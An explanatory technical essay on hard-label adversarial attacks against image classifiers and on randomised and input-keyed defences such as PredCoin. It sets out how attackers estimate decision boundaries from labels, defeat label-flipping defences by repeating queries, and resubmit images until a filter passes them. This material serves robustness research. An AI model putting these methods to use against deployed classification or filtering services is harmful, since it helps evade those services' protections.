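# Replacing randomness with input-dependent choices in classifier defences

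## How an attacker fools a classifier by watching its labels

An input-keyed choice is a defensive decision that a classifier computes from its input by a fixed rule, where an earlier design would choose at random. Attackers can learn to fool an image classifier just by sending it pictures and watching which labels it returns, and random answers to some of those pictures give them less to learn from. But an attacker who sends the same picture several times will notice that the answers disagree, which is itself a clue. With an input-keyed choice, identical pictures always get identical answers. How much this hinders an attacker depends on how the attacker was using the labels.

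A classifier is a function f that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier, the input x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. The model computes a score for every label, and f returns the label with the highest score. Most of the research uses two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32 by 32 pixel images (d = 3,072), and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of photographs, usually at 224 by 224 pixels (d = 150,528). The labels divide the space of possible images into regions. The decision boundary is the set of points where two regions meet, and at these points the two highest scores are equal.

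An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that it falls on the wrong side of that boundary. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe a network that correctly labels a photograph "tiger cat" but labels it "bus" after a small and very specific change to the pixels. A targeted attack, which must produce one particular wrong label, is much harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label.

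Researchers measure the size of the change with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the d numbers. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 therefore lets the attacker alter every colour value in the picture by up to about 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attack success rate is the share of test images for which the attack finds a mislabelled version within the stated distance.

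### What the attacker can see

An attacker who has a copy of the model can compute directly which pixel changes will do the most damage. An attacker who sees only the model's scores can estimate this by changing the input slightly and watching how the scores change. In a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the label that the classifier returns for each query. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) specifies that this attacker has no access to the model's architecture, parameters, gradients, scores or training data.

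Ordinary customers of many commercial services see only the labels. Brendel and colleagues tried their attack on two of Clarifai's recognition models, one for brands and one for celebrities. An attacker using such a service is limited by the number of queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, noted that Google's cloud vision service at the time allowed 1,800 requests a minute, that each request costs money, and that an operator may treat a burst of similar queries as fraud. Papers in this field therefore compare attacks by how well they perform with a given number of queries.

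A label gives an attacker little information. Far from the decision boundary, small changes to an input don't change its label, so the attacker learns nothing from them. Neighbouring points get different labels only near the boundary, which is why hard-label attacks concentrate nearly all their effort there.

### One round of HopSkipJumpAttack

The original image is x*, and φ(z) is +1 if the classifier gives image z a label other than the original one, and −1 if it gives the original label. The attacker can work out φ from the label alone. The attacker starts with any mislabelled image, however bad it looks, such as the original with enough random noise added. Each round of the attack then has three parts.

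The first step is a binary search. The label changes somewhere on the straight line between the mislabelled image and x*. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeats. In the ℓ2 version, Chen and colleagues stop when the remaining interval is a fraction d^(−3/2) of the line, which takes 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for an ImageNet one. The attacker is now at a point x_t just past the boundary.

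Next the attacker has to find out which way the boundary faces. The attacker picks B random directions u_1, …, u_B, each of length 1, moves a small distance δ from x_t along each, queries the B resulting images, and computes

(1/B) Σ φ(x_t + δu_b) u_b.

The attacker adds up the directions that led to a wrong label, subtracts the ones that led back to the original label, and divides by B. This estimates the gradient, which here means the direction that leads most directly away from the original label. At the boundary, this direction is perpendicular to the boundary.

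Suppose, for a worked case, that an image had only two numbers, that the boundary near x_t were a vertical line, and that everything to its right got a wrong label. The true perpendicular is then (1, 0). Six sample directions might go like this:

| Direction u | Side on which the query lands | φ | φ·u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.60) | right | +1 | (0.80, 0.60) |
| (0.60, −0.80) | right | +1 | (0.60, −0.80) |
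| (−0.60, −0.80) | left | −1 | (0.60, 0.80) |
| (−0.80, 0.60) | left | −1 | (0.80, −0.60) |
| (0.28, 0.96) | right | +1 | (0.28, 0.96) |
| (−0.96, 0.28) | left | −1 | (0.96, −0.28) |

The last column adds up to (4.04, 0.68), and its average is about (0.67, 0.11). The attacker got this arrow from six yes-or-no answers, and it is less than ten degrees off the true perpendicular.

The reason it works is visible in the last column. Every first entry is positive. A direction that crosses the boundary already points right and counts as it stands; a direction that falls short points left, and the minus sign turns it round. So the components across the boundary always reinforce one another. The components along the boundary have no such preference, since a step up and a step down are equally likely to come with either sign, and over many samples they cancel. Chen and colleagues prove the general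 version: if the scores vary smoothly, the expected estimate lines up exactly with the true gradient as δ shrinks to zero. (In practice x_t sits slightly past the boundary, so +1 comes up too often, and they subtract the average of φ from each answer to reduce the noise.)

The method works better in two dimensions than in thousands, where a random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary and each answer reveals little about the perpendicular. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that for B sample directions at right angles to each other in d dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between estimate and truth averages (2(B − 1)/π + 1)/d. Random directions in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the formula is a fair guide here. With B = 100, it gives a cosine of about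 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.02 for an ImageNet one, where 1 would be perfect. These values are low, but a single random guess on CIFAR-10 would typically reach only 0.018, and the attacker can try again every round.

At the end of each round, the attacker moves from x_t along the estimated gradient, away from the boundary and further into the region of mislabelled images. In round t, the step size starts at the current distance from x* divided by √t, and the attacker halves it until the new image gets a wrong label. The next binary search runs along the line from this image back to x*, which crosses the boundary at a different point, usually one closer to x*. The attacker stops getting closer when the line from x* meets the boundary at a right angle, because then no nearby boundary point is closer. Chen and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to such a point when it uses the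 true gradient.

Most of the queries go to the middle step, gradient estimation. The batch starts at B = 100 and grows with √t, so ten rounds take about 2,250 queries for gradient estimates, compared with about 180 for binary searches on CIFAR-10. Gradient estimation is therefore the obvious step for a defender to disrupt, and *PredCoin* (Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2021) targets it with random answers.

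### Other ways to use the labels

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, the oldest of the group, starts from a mislabelled image and takes random steps along the boundary, keeping those that leave the image mislabelled as it moves closer to the original. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) looks for the direction from the original image in which the boundary is nearest, and uses one query at the current boundary distance to test whether a slightly different direction is better. As *RobustBlack* (2024) describes it, Sign Flip Attack works under an ℓ∞ limit by repeatedly shrinking the perturbation and then flipping the signs of a few randomly chosen entries.

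Like HopSkipJumpAttack, Sign-OPT multiplies random directions by +1 or −1 and adds them up, but its directions tilt a ray instead of displacing a point. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still uses this ±1 sum, applying it in a compressed representation of the image.

The attacks that now do best under an ℓ∞ limit mostly skip the averaging. Successful ℓ∞ perturbations tend to change every number by the full allowance, so these attacks search only for the sign of each change. RayS, from 2020, starts with all signs positive, flips the signs of half the image, then quarters, then eighths, and keeps a flip whenever it brings the boundary closer. Each decision uses only a handful of labels, so a defence that relies on ruining an average over hundreds of queries may not stop the attack.

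### How many queries it takes now

In 2019 Cheng and colleagues could still write that hard-label attacks typically needed more than 20,000 queries for a single image. For an untargeted attack under an ℓ∞ limit on an undefended ImageNet model, a typical image now takes a few dozen, and a thousand queries are enough for nearly all images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, introduce DPAttack, which refines the RayS idea by choosing its first sign pattern from the frequency statistics of the image. They ran it and its rivals on 200 images against ResNet-50, a standard network, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05:

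| Attack | Success at 100 queries | At 1,000 | At 5,000 | Median queries per success (budget 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 15.0% | 20.5% | 21.0% | 150 |
| RayS | 25.0% | 89.5% | 100% | 226 |
| ADBA (compares two sign patterns at a time) | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% | 97 |
| DPAttack | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 36 |

Liu and colleagues report that DPAttack needed between 10 and 20 queries on four commercial image-labelling services, including Google's and Tencent's, while ADBA needed tens or hundreds.

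The table's figure for HopSkipJumpAttack may be too low. Chen and colleagues reported a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on a 50-layer ResNet, so at least half of their images were well inside a limit of 0.05. Liu and colleagues report only 21%. Yuan and colleagues report 19.2% at 5,000 queries, though with a tighter limit of 0.03 and a different network. Chen and colleagues used only 100 images from ten classes, and the later groups may have run the attack with other settings, but the published figures are not enough to explain the discrepancy. The newer attacks are surely faster, but probably by less than the table shows.

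With the tighter limit of 0.03, Yuan and colleagues' GuidedRay succeeds on 67.6% of ImageNet images at 1,000 queries and 93.9% at 5,000. RayS scores 67.6% and 93.4% in the same test, so attackers could already get most of the gain in this setting by 2020. In 2021, Guo and colleagues tested PredCoin against the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign Flip Attack, but not RayS.

Targeted attacks need far more queries. Given one sample picture of the target class, GuidedRay reaches a 40.2% success rate on ImageNet at 5,000 queries, even with a very loose perturbation limit of 0.2. With thirty sample pictures, it reaches 77.4%.

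Attacks that minimise ℓ2 distance are also slower, and among them the averaging methods remain competitive. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful once the distance falls below √(0.001·d), about 16.4 for the 299-by-299 images they use with the network Inception-v4. The average distance for HopSkipJumpAttack drops below this threshold between 6,000 and 8,000 queries. CGBA-H, an attack from 2023, reaches 15.1 after 2,000 queries. The best result at 2,000 queries, 9.9, comes from a version of Xu and colleagues' own attack guided by two surrogate models, which are networks the attacker has that do a similar job to the target.

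### Two ways to resist

Adversarial training, as set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), trains the network on attacked versions of the training images instead of the originals. TRADES is a later variant that explicitly balances accuracy on ordinary images against resistance to attack. Both methods greatly weaken hard-label attacks. In the tests of Yuan and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the success rate of targeted GuidedRay at 5,000 queries falls from 81.0% to 5.7% under either method, and that of HopSkipJumpAttack falls from 51.8% to little more than 1%. Both methods require the defender to retrain the whole model.

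The other approach leaves the model unchanged but makes its answers unreliable. A randomised classifier is a function f(x; r), where r is a random number that the system draws afresh for each query, so the same image x can get different labels on different queries. The randomness can come from noise on the input, a random crop, or a coin toss over the final label, as in PredCoin. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) define such a classifier as one whose answers to repeated queries of the same input are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

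HopSkipJumpAttack does not account for false labels. Its binary search never rechecks an answer, so a single false label can make it discard the half of the line that contains the boundary. In the gradient estimate, a false label makes the attacker subtract a direction that should have been added. If the first of the six answers in the worked example were false, the length of the average would fall from 0.68 to 0.42, and its direction would move from ten degrees on one side of the true perpendicular to twelve degrees on the other.

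## Random label flips and how repeated queries expose them

PredCoin returns false labels to distort the attacker's gradient estimate. A second, much smaller network, the detector, uses the classifier's confidence scores to predict whether a query is part of an attack. If the detector flags a query, PredCoin chooses at random whether to return a false label. Otherwise, it returns the classifier's usual label.

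### A detector and a coin

The classifier computes its confidence in every label. The detector takes the three highest confidences in descending order, without their labels, and returns a number between 0 and 1. If that number reaches a threshold γ, the system flags the query and returns either the top-ranked or the second-ranked label, each with probability 1/2. Near a decision boundary, these are normally the labels on either side of it, so returning the second-ranked label misleads the attacker about which side the query fell on.

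Guo and colleagues first tried a detector that took the image as input. On CIFAR-10 it was right at most 71% of the time, probably because a gradient query looks almost exactly like the image it came from. The classifier's confidences separate gradient queries from ordinary images much better. A clear photograph of a truck usually gets one confidence near 1 and the rest near 0, while a gradient query lies close to the decision boundary, where the top two confidences are nearly equal. To make training examples, they ran HopSkipJumpAttack's sampling step on ordinary images. Training takes less than half an hour on one graphics card.

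On CIFAR-10 the detector wrongly flagged 2.16% of ordinary images. It missed 2.41% of the queries from HopSkipJumpAttack, 2.42% from Sign-OPT, 2.47% from Sign Flip Attack and 8.82% from the Boundary Attack. With the threshold γ close to 0, the detector flagged nearly everything. This lowered accuracy by at least 10 points and also made the classifier easier to attack, presumably because wrong labels then appeared next to the original image. Protection was much better at around 0.09 but declined above 0.3 as the detector missed more queries.

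The effect on the gradient estimate takes one line to work out. Let φ be the true answer, +1 or −1, to a query in direction u. The attacker receives φ half the time and −φ half the time, so the expected contribution of that direction to the average is

½·φu + ½·(−φu) = 0.

The same holds for every flagged direction, and the expected estimate is the zero vector. A real batch still adds up to a nonzero vector, but that vector is noise unrelated to the boundary.

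The cancellation is imperfect because the detector misses some queries, which then get true answers. If the misses are spread evenly over the directions, about 2.4% of the original signal remains in HopSkipJumpAttack's average.

### What the coin did to four attacks

Guo and colleagues ran four attacks on ResNet-50 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 correctly classified test images from each dataset. The table gives the median distance between the original image and the attack's best result after 50,000 queries, first without PredCoin and then with it. A larger distance means a more visible change.

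| Attack | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | ImageNet, ℓ2 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.132 → 1.119 | 0.017 → 0.074 | 2.709 → 10.180 | 0.030 → 0.166 |
| Sign-OPT | 0.102 → 1.523 | not run | 0.912 → 9.201 | not run |
| Sign Flip Attack | 0.134 → 2.398 | 0.003 → 0.055 | 2.295 → 39.048 | 0.003 → 0.126 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.094 → 0.431 | 0.006 → 0.043 | 0.842 → 7.214 | 0.006 → 0.122 |

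On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the defence raised the largest change HopSkipJumpAttack made to any colour value from 1.5 steps out of 255 to 31, which is easy to see. The defence was weakest against the same attack on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2. It made the distance more than four times larger but didn't stop the attack, because the new distance was still only 0.431. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, that is about two steps per value, which few people would notice.

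HopSkipJumpAttack also kept improving as it sent more queries. Its median on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.564 at 30,000 queries to 0.431 at 50,000, while Sign Flip Attack's barely changed (2.423 to 2.398). Guo and colleagues attribute this to the many samples HopSkipJumpAttack needs for its gradient step. The small signal from missed queries may be part of the reason, since a larger batch would make it easier to detect.

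These results date from February 2021 and leave out RayS and its faster successors.

An attacker who knows about the detector might try to evade it. For each sample direction, Guo and colleagues looked for the smallest step δ that would take the query outside the flagged region. They found one for only about 6% of the directions, and those steps were large, which makes the gradient estimate less accurate. In most settings the modified attack did worse than the original, and the random label flips turned out to be easier to attack than the detector.

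### Sending each query several times

If an attacker repeats a flagged query exactly, the system again decides at random whether to flip the label. Repeats of an unflagged query always get the same label.

Majority voting, the obvious way to recover the classifier's top label from repeated queries, fails when the flip rate is exactly 1/2. If the classifier ranks "cat" first and "dog" second, each answer is equally likely to be "cat" or "dog". The same is true if it ranks "dog" first and "cat" second, so even a thousand answers don't reveal which label it ranks first.

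But two different answers to the same query prove that the detector flagged it. The detector flags queries near the decision boundary, so an attacker can repeat a query to test whether it is near the boundary. This is the uncertainty channel, meaning the information an attacker gets from whether, and how often, the answers to a query vary.

The test fails only if all k answers to a flagged query agree. The first answer can be either label, and each of the other k − 1 matches it with probability 1/2, so the test fails with probability (1/2)^(k−1). An attacker can also stop at the first disagreement, with k as the limit, and would then send a flagged query 3 − (1/2)^(k−2) times on average, which is less than 3 for any k.

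| Limit k on answers per query | Chance that a flagged query's answers all agree | Average queries spent on a flagged query |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 25% | 2.50 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 2.75 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 2.88 |
| 6 | 3.1% | 2.94 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 2.98 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 3.00 |

Guo and colleagues built this uncertainty-aware attack themselves, on top of HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign Flip Attack, and ran it on CIFAR-10. PredCoin weakened as k rose, and from k = 5 it no longer disrupted the gradient estimate.

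The attack works because the flagged points form a band along both sides of the decision boundary. The attacker can't locate the true boundary inside the band, but can find its edge. On the original image's side of the boundary, the classifier always returns the original label outside the band and returns a wrong label about half the time inside it. The attacker can therefore treat this edge as the boundary and run the usual attack on it, setting φ to −1 when all k answers are the original label and to +1 when any is wrong.

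That is the most plausible reading of the method, but the published pseudocode differs from it. Algorithm 2 in the appendix to *PredCoin* adds up the k values of φ and records −1 if the total is zero and +1 otherwise. Everywhere else in the paper φ is +1 or −1, so a total of zero would require equal numbers of right and wrong labels, which is impossible with k = 5. With even k, the chance of an equal split on a flagged query falls from 50% at k = 2 to 37.5% at k = 4 and 31% at k = 6, so the attack would get worse with more repeats, but in the experiments it got better. Guo and colleagues probably counted a wrong label as 1 and the original label as 0 when they ran it. The pseudocode then makes sense, because a total of zero means that all k repeats returned the original label.

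The finished images lie inside the band, and Guo and colleagues note that these images fool the system only half the time. The undefended classifier may label many of them correctly, in which case the random flip causes the error.

Guo and colleagues see two drawbacks in the attack, its 50% success rate and the ease with which an operator could spot the same image arriving several times. But spotting repeats requires a record of past queries, and in PredCoin's stated setting the defender sees only the current one. Guo and colleagues also reject stateful detection, which stores past queries to find suspiciously similar ones, partly because an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. That objection also applies to spotting repeated images. Their remedy was to replace the coin with a parity rule computed from the input.

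### Flip rates below one half

Lowering the flip rate further below 1/2 means an attacker needs more queries to detect the flag but fewer to recover the unflipped label. With a flip rate of ε, the chance that k answers all agree is (1 − ε)^k + ε^k. At ε = 10%, five answers to a flagged query all agree 59% of the time, compared with 6% for a fair coin, so the attacker is more likely to miss the flag. However, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1% of the time.

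An attacker who is estimating a gradient doesn't need to repeat queries. At flip rate ε, the average answer is (1 − ε)φ − εφ = (1 − 2ε)φ, where φ is the answer without a flip. For a fixed number of query directions, the useful part of the estimate therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε, while the random sideways part stays the same size. The sideways part shrinks with the square root of the number of directions, so the attacker can restore the original ratio between the two parts by using 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many directions.

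Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made this precise in PopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJumpAttack for randomised classifiers. Let C be the expected cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true gradient, d the number of values in the image and n the number of sample directions. Then approximately

C = 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/(nα²)), and so n = C²/(1 − C²) × (d − 1)/α².

The quantity α measures how much each answer reveals. If the boundary is sharp and the samples are centred on it, α = (1 − 2ε)√(2/π). With no flips, 100 directions on a CIFAR-10 image give C ≈ 0.14. The table shows how many directions are needed to keep C at about 0.14 when labels are flipped.

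| Flip rate ε | Factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² | Directions needed in place of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 | 123 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 156 |
| 25% | 4 | 400 |
| 40% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 45% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 49% | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| 50% | infinite | no number is enough |

Flips do far more damage to the binary search. If 5% of answers are false, an 18-query search on a CIFAR-10 image has a 60% chance of containing at least one false answer, and HopSkipJumpAttack never rechecks answers. PopSkipJump replaces this search with a statistical one. It assumes that the probability of getting the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images, and it keeps a running estimate of the curve's centre, its steepness and the overall noise level. Each query is made at the point where the answer is expected to be most informative. The search stops when further queries would outnumber the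 queries they save in the gradient step. The formula above then sets the size of the gradient batch.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the attacks on a classifier that replaced a fixed share of its labels with other labels chosen at random. They used MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. The table gives the median distance reached, with the median number of queries in brackets. The distances have their own scale, so they can only be compared with others in the table.

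| Labels replaced | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJumpAttack | HopSkipJumpAttack, majority of 3 | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 (14,270) | 0.61 (12,844) | 0.59 (38,532) | 0.46 (27,560) |
| 5% | 0.63 (17,856) | 2.16 (13,333) | 0.75 (42,009) | 15.58 (27,561) |
| 10% | 0.65 (17,931) | 3.67 (13,108) | 1.32 (40,813) | 15.84 (27,551) |

False labels on 5% of queries were enough to make both older attacks ineffective, and taking a majority vote over three answers did not improve the Boundary Attack (15.60 at 5%). The flips had little effect on PopSkipJump, which needed only 26% more queries at a 10% flip rate, well under the 56% that the formula gives. One likely reason is that randomly replacing an already wrong label restores the original label only one time in nine, so the attacker received false answers less often than the nominal rate.

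The PopSkipJump paper also tested its attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against several randomised defences that other researchers had proposed, including adding noise to the image, cropping it at random, and switching off random parts of the network. In each case the attack got about as close to the original image as HopSkipJumpAttack did on the same network without randomness. At the highest noise levels, though, it could take a million queries, so randomness would still give some protection if the operator can limit attackers to fewer queries than that.

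PredCoin wasn't among the defences they tested, and it doesn't fit their model, because the probability of the original label doesn't follow an S-shaped curve. Along a line through the flagged band, it drops from 1 to 1/2, stays there, and then drops to 0. By the formula, the coin is strong against an attacker who simply averages. With 2.41% of queries missed, the overall flip rate near the boundary is about 48.8%, and the attacker would need some 1,700 times as many directions. Repeating queries to find the edge of the band requires far fewer queries in total. With k = 5, the attacker makes at most five queries per direction and misreads at most 6% of the flagged ones, so the gradient step takes less than six times as many queries as it would without the defence. Nobody appears to have tested either the 1,700-fold or the sixfold figure, both of which are calculations.

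The newest hard-label attacks again assume that a classifier always gives the same image the same label. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, define GuidedRay's target as a fixed function from images to labels, which excludes classifiers that flip labels at random. An attacker could probably add repeated queries to such attacks, and with k = 5 this would multiply the number of queries by at most five.

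### Random scores and random inputs

Most other random defences against query attacks are designed for attackers who see scores. In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise to the reported probabilities, keeping the chance of changing the top label below a chosen limit. Averaging n answers cuts the variance of this noise by a factor of n. In their tests, the defence still reduced the success of a score-based attack that averaged the model's answers, but an attacker with full access to the model got past it with a few samples.

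*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes a defence that multiplies all the model's raw scores by one random factor. This distorts the confidences but keeps their order, so the label never changes. The paper points out that the defence therefore gives no protection against hard-label attacks.

Noise added to the input can change the label because it enters before the prediction. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tested such a defence on ImageNet against Square Attack, a strong score-based attack. With the larger of two noise levels, the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 under attack rose from 1.6% to 53.3%, while 4.2% of the images it had labelled correctly before the attack came out wrong. A hard-label attacker therefore faces a randomised classifier whose flip rate is highest at the boundary and decreases with distance from it, as PopSkipJump's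 S-shaped curve describes.

Fu and colleagues' own defence distorts the gap between the two highest scores, using a fixed rule to report either a "high" or a "low" value. They considered choosing between the two at random but decided against it, because an attacker could resend an input until both values appeared. The larger value rises and falls with the true gap, so the attacker could follow it and ignore the other. This leak would be worse than PredCoin's, where seeing both labels doesn't reveal which one the model ranks first.

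The paper gives the expected number of queries needed to expose the random version as 1 + 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the high value, or 5 for a fair coin. The random version is even easier to expose than that, because the correct figure is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, or 3 for a fair coin. The first query gives one answer, and it takes two more, on average, to get a different one.

### Sending one picture until it passes

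An attacker who wants to get a banned image past a filter only has to succeed once, and can keep sending the same file without learning anything from the answers. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who ask their parents for the same thing until they get it.

If a randomised classifier labels an input correctly with probability p, and each query is an independent draw, the chance that it is right N times in a row is p^N. Even at p = 0.98, the chance that it is right on all of 100 submissions is 0.98^100, or about 13%. A deterministic classifier gives the same input the same label every time.

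Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of repeated queries on CIFAR-10 with randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped them into votes of different sizes. For comparison, they built a deterministic version that reuses the same noise for every query. The random version's accuracy fell as the attacker made more attempts, and it fell below the deterministic version's even with 100 copies per vote, the number in the original design. The deterministic version's accuracy stayed constant, because it misclassifies the same images every time and resubmitting an image doesn't add errors.

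Evaluations can easily miss this attack because their rules often exclude it. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) defines robustness through a game in which the attacker may submit only one candidate for each original image. This rule reasonably stops an attacker from inflating the score with near-copies of one success, but it also hides the benefit of resending an image. In the paper's experiments, each attack image either always succeeded or always failed when the defence had no randomness. With random noise on the pixels, many succeeded some of the time, so an attacker could resend them until they worked.

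PredCoin's coin flip favours an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. An image from the uncertainty-aware attack fools the system with probability 1/2, so at least one of five submissions succeeds 97% of the time. An attacker can also get wrong labels for some unaltered images. PredCoin lowers ImageNet accuracy by 6.31 points because the detector flags some correctly labelled images, and the coin then gets them wrong half the time. Such images must therefore make up at least 12.6% of the test set, which is twice the accuracy loss. For these images, about one in eight, ten submissions would produce at least one wrong label 99.9% of the time.

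## The parity rule that replaces the coin flip

Repeated queries help an attacker only because the coin flip can come out differently each time. Guo and colleagues propose using a number computed from the image to decide whether to change the label, so the same image always gets the same answer.

### The rule step by step

The detector stays as it was, and only the treatment of flagged queries changes. For each one, the system does the following:

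1. It adds up all the outputs of the classifier's first convolution layer.
2. It takes the last digit of that sum.
3. If the digit is even, it returns the second-ranked label. If the digit is odd, it returns the top-ranked one.

The opposite convention works equally well if the operator uses it consistently. The paper describes step 3 as changing φ, the +1 or −1 that the attacker derives from each label. The system can't change φ directly because it doesn't know which image the attacker started from, but near a decision boundary, returning the second-ranked label normally has the same effect.

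A convolution layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the products to get an output. The classifier computes these outputs anyway, so the only extra computation the rule needs is the addition in step 1.

A toy case has a single filter with rows (0.5, −0.3) and (0.2, 0.4), and a grey image A with rows (0.52, 0.47, 0.31), (0.66, 0.58, 0.40) and (0.73, 0.61, 0.35). The filter fits in four positions on the image. Image B is the same as A except that its top-left value is 0.53.

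| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter at top left | 0.483 | 0.488 |
| Filter at top right | 0.418 | 0.418 |
| Filter at bottom left | 0.546 | 0.546 |
| Filter at bottom right | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Sum | 1.879 | 1.884 |
| Last digit | 9 (odd) | 4 (even) |
| Label returned if flagged | top-ranked | second-ranked |

Nobody could see the difference between the two images, but the system changes the label of B and not of A.

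### What the rule has to get right

The rule must give the same answer whenever a query is repeated exactly, or the attacker can detect flagged queries as before. Across the attacker's sample points, the flips must also be balanced and unrelated to the sampling directions, or the gradient estimate won't average to zero.

The first property follows from the definition, since the image alone determines the digit. The rule doesn't guarantee the second. Guo and colleagues call it intuitive that the complexity and non-linearity of deep networks make the digit even about half the time, but they don't report a count of even and odd digits or discuss whether the flips depend on direction.

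Flipping exactly half of the answers is not enough. In the earlier example with six sample directions and a vertical boundary, the true answers averaged (0.67, 0.11), close to the correct direction of (1, 0). If a rule flipped the answers to the three queries that moved least across the boundary, the average would become (0.18, −0.21), which is 49 degrees off but still points into the mislabelled region. A remainder like this shrinks as the batch grows if the flips are random, but would not if they followed a pattern like this one.

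Fu and colleagues use a fixed rule to choose whether the system reports a high or a low score gap. They divide the range of the gap into narrow alternating intervals, and the reported value depends on which interval the gap falls in. With half of the range set to "high", 49.93% of ImageNet validation images got the high value, which is some evidence that the rule is balanced. They also compared the fixed rule with a coin flip on three networks, using four versions of Square Attack, and accuracy under attack differed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

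That result shows balance across thousands of different photographs. But an attacker estimating a gradient sends hundreds of near-copies of one photograph, and even a rule that is perfectly balanced over a dataset can treat them all alike. In PredCoin itself, the parity rule also lowers accuracy slightly more than the coin does, which is a small sign of imbalance.

### How fine the digit must be

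The appeal to non-linearity is also doubtful. A convolution layer by itself only multiplies and adds, so the sum is a linear function of the image unless the system applies a non-linear activation first. In the toy case, raising the top-left value by 0.01 raises the sum by 0.005, whatever the rest of the image looks like. The only non-linear step is taking the last digit. The rule divides the space of images into parallel stripes, and the system changes the label in every second stripe.

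Whether the flips balance therefore depends on the width of the stripes relative to the spacing of the attacker's sample points. If the sums for one batch span several units of the last digit, about half will be even. If they all fall within one unit, the system changes every label in the batch or none. Changing every label only reverses the estimated arrow, and an attacker who suspects this can try both directions.

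The next table shows this calculation for normally distributed sums, with the batch centred in the middle of a stripe, which is the worst case for the defender. The calculation assumes that the stripes are unrelated to the direction of the boundary. Nobody appears to have tested it.

| Standard deviation of the sums, in units of the last digit | Share of the gradient signal that survives, possibly reversed |
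|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 | almost none |

HopSkipJumpAttack samples points very close together. Chen and colleagues place each sample at a distance δ from the boundary point, where δ is the current distance from the original image divided by d, the number of colour values. For a CIFAR-10 image at distance 1, δ is about 0.0003. If each colour value has a weight of 1 in the sum, the sums in a batch also have a standard deviation of about 0.0003. A last digit in the fourth decimal place would then be fine enough, but with one in the third place, up to three-quarters of the signal would survive.

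Guo and colleagues don't specify a decimal place. If "last digit" means the last one the computer stores, the format of the numbers matters. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, holds about seven significant digits. With the same weights and an average colour value of 0.5, the sum for a CIFAR-10 image is about 1,500, where neighbouring stored values are 0.00012 apart. The batch is spread over fewer than three of these steps. For an ImageNet image at distance 10, the steps are over a hundred times wider than the spread. (Real filters have positive and negative weights that partly cancel, which makes the sum smaller and the steps finer, so these figures are rough.)

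The digit might still vary between sample points on ImageNet, but only because of rounding errors that build up during the addition. Those errors could pass for a coin flip, but they are also the hardest part of the calculation to reproduce.

### When exact repeats disagree

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 1000.4 and rounds to 1000 both times, so the total is 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000.8 and rounds to 1001, which makes the total odd instead of even.

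The hardware and its software determine the order. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes cases in which the same model labels identical inputs differently on different hardware. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports small deviations that depend on the batch, the group of inputs that a graphics processor handles together. A busy service may run on several kinds of machine and batch its customers' requests differently from moment to moment.

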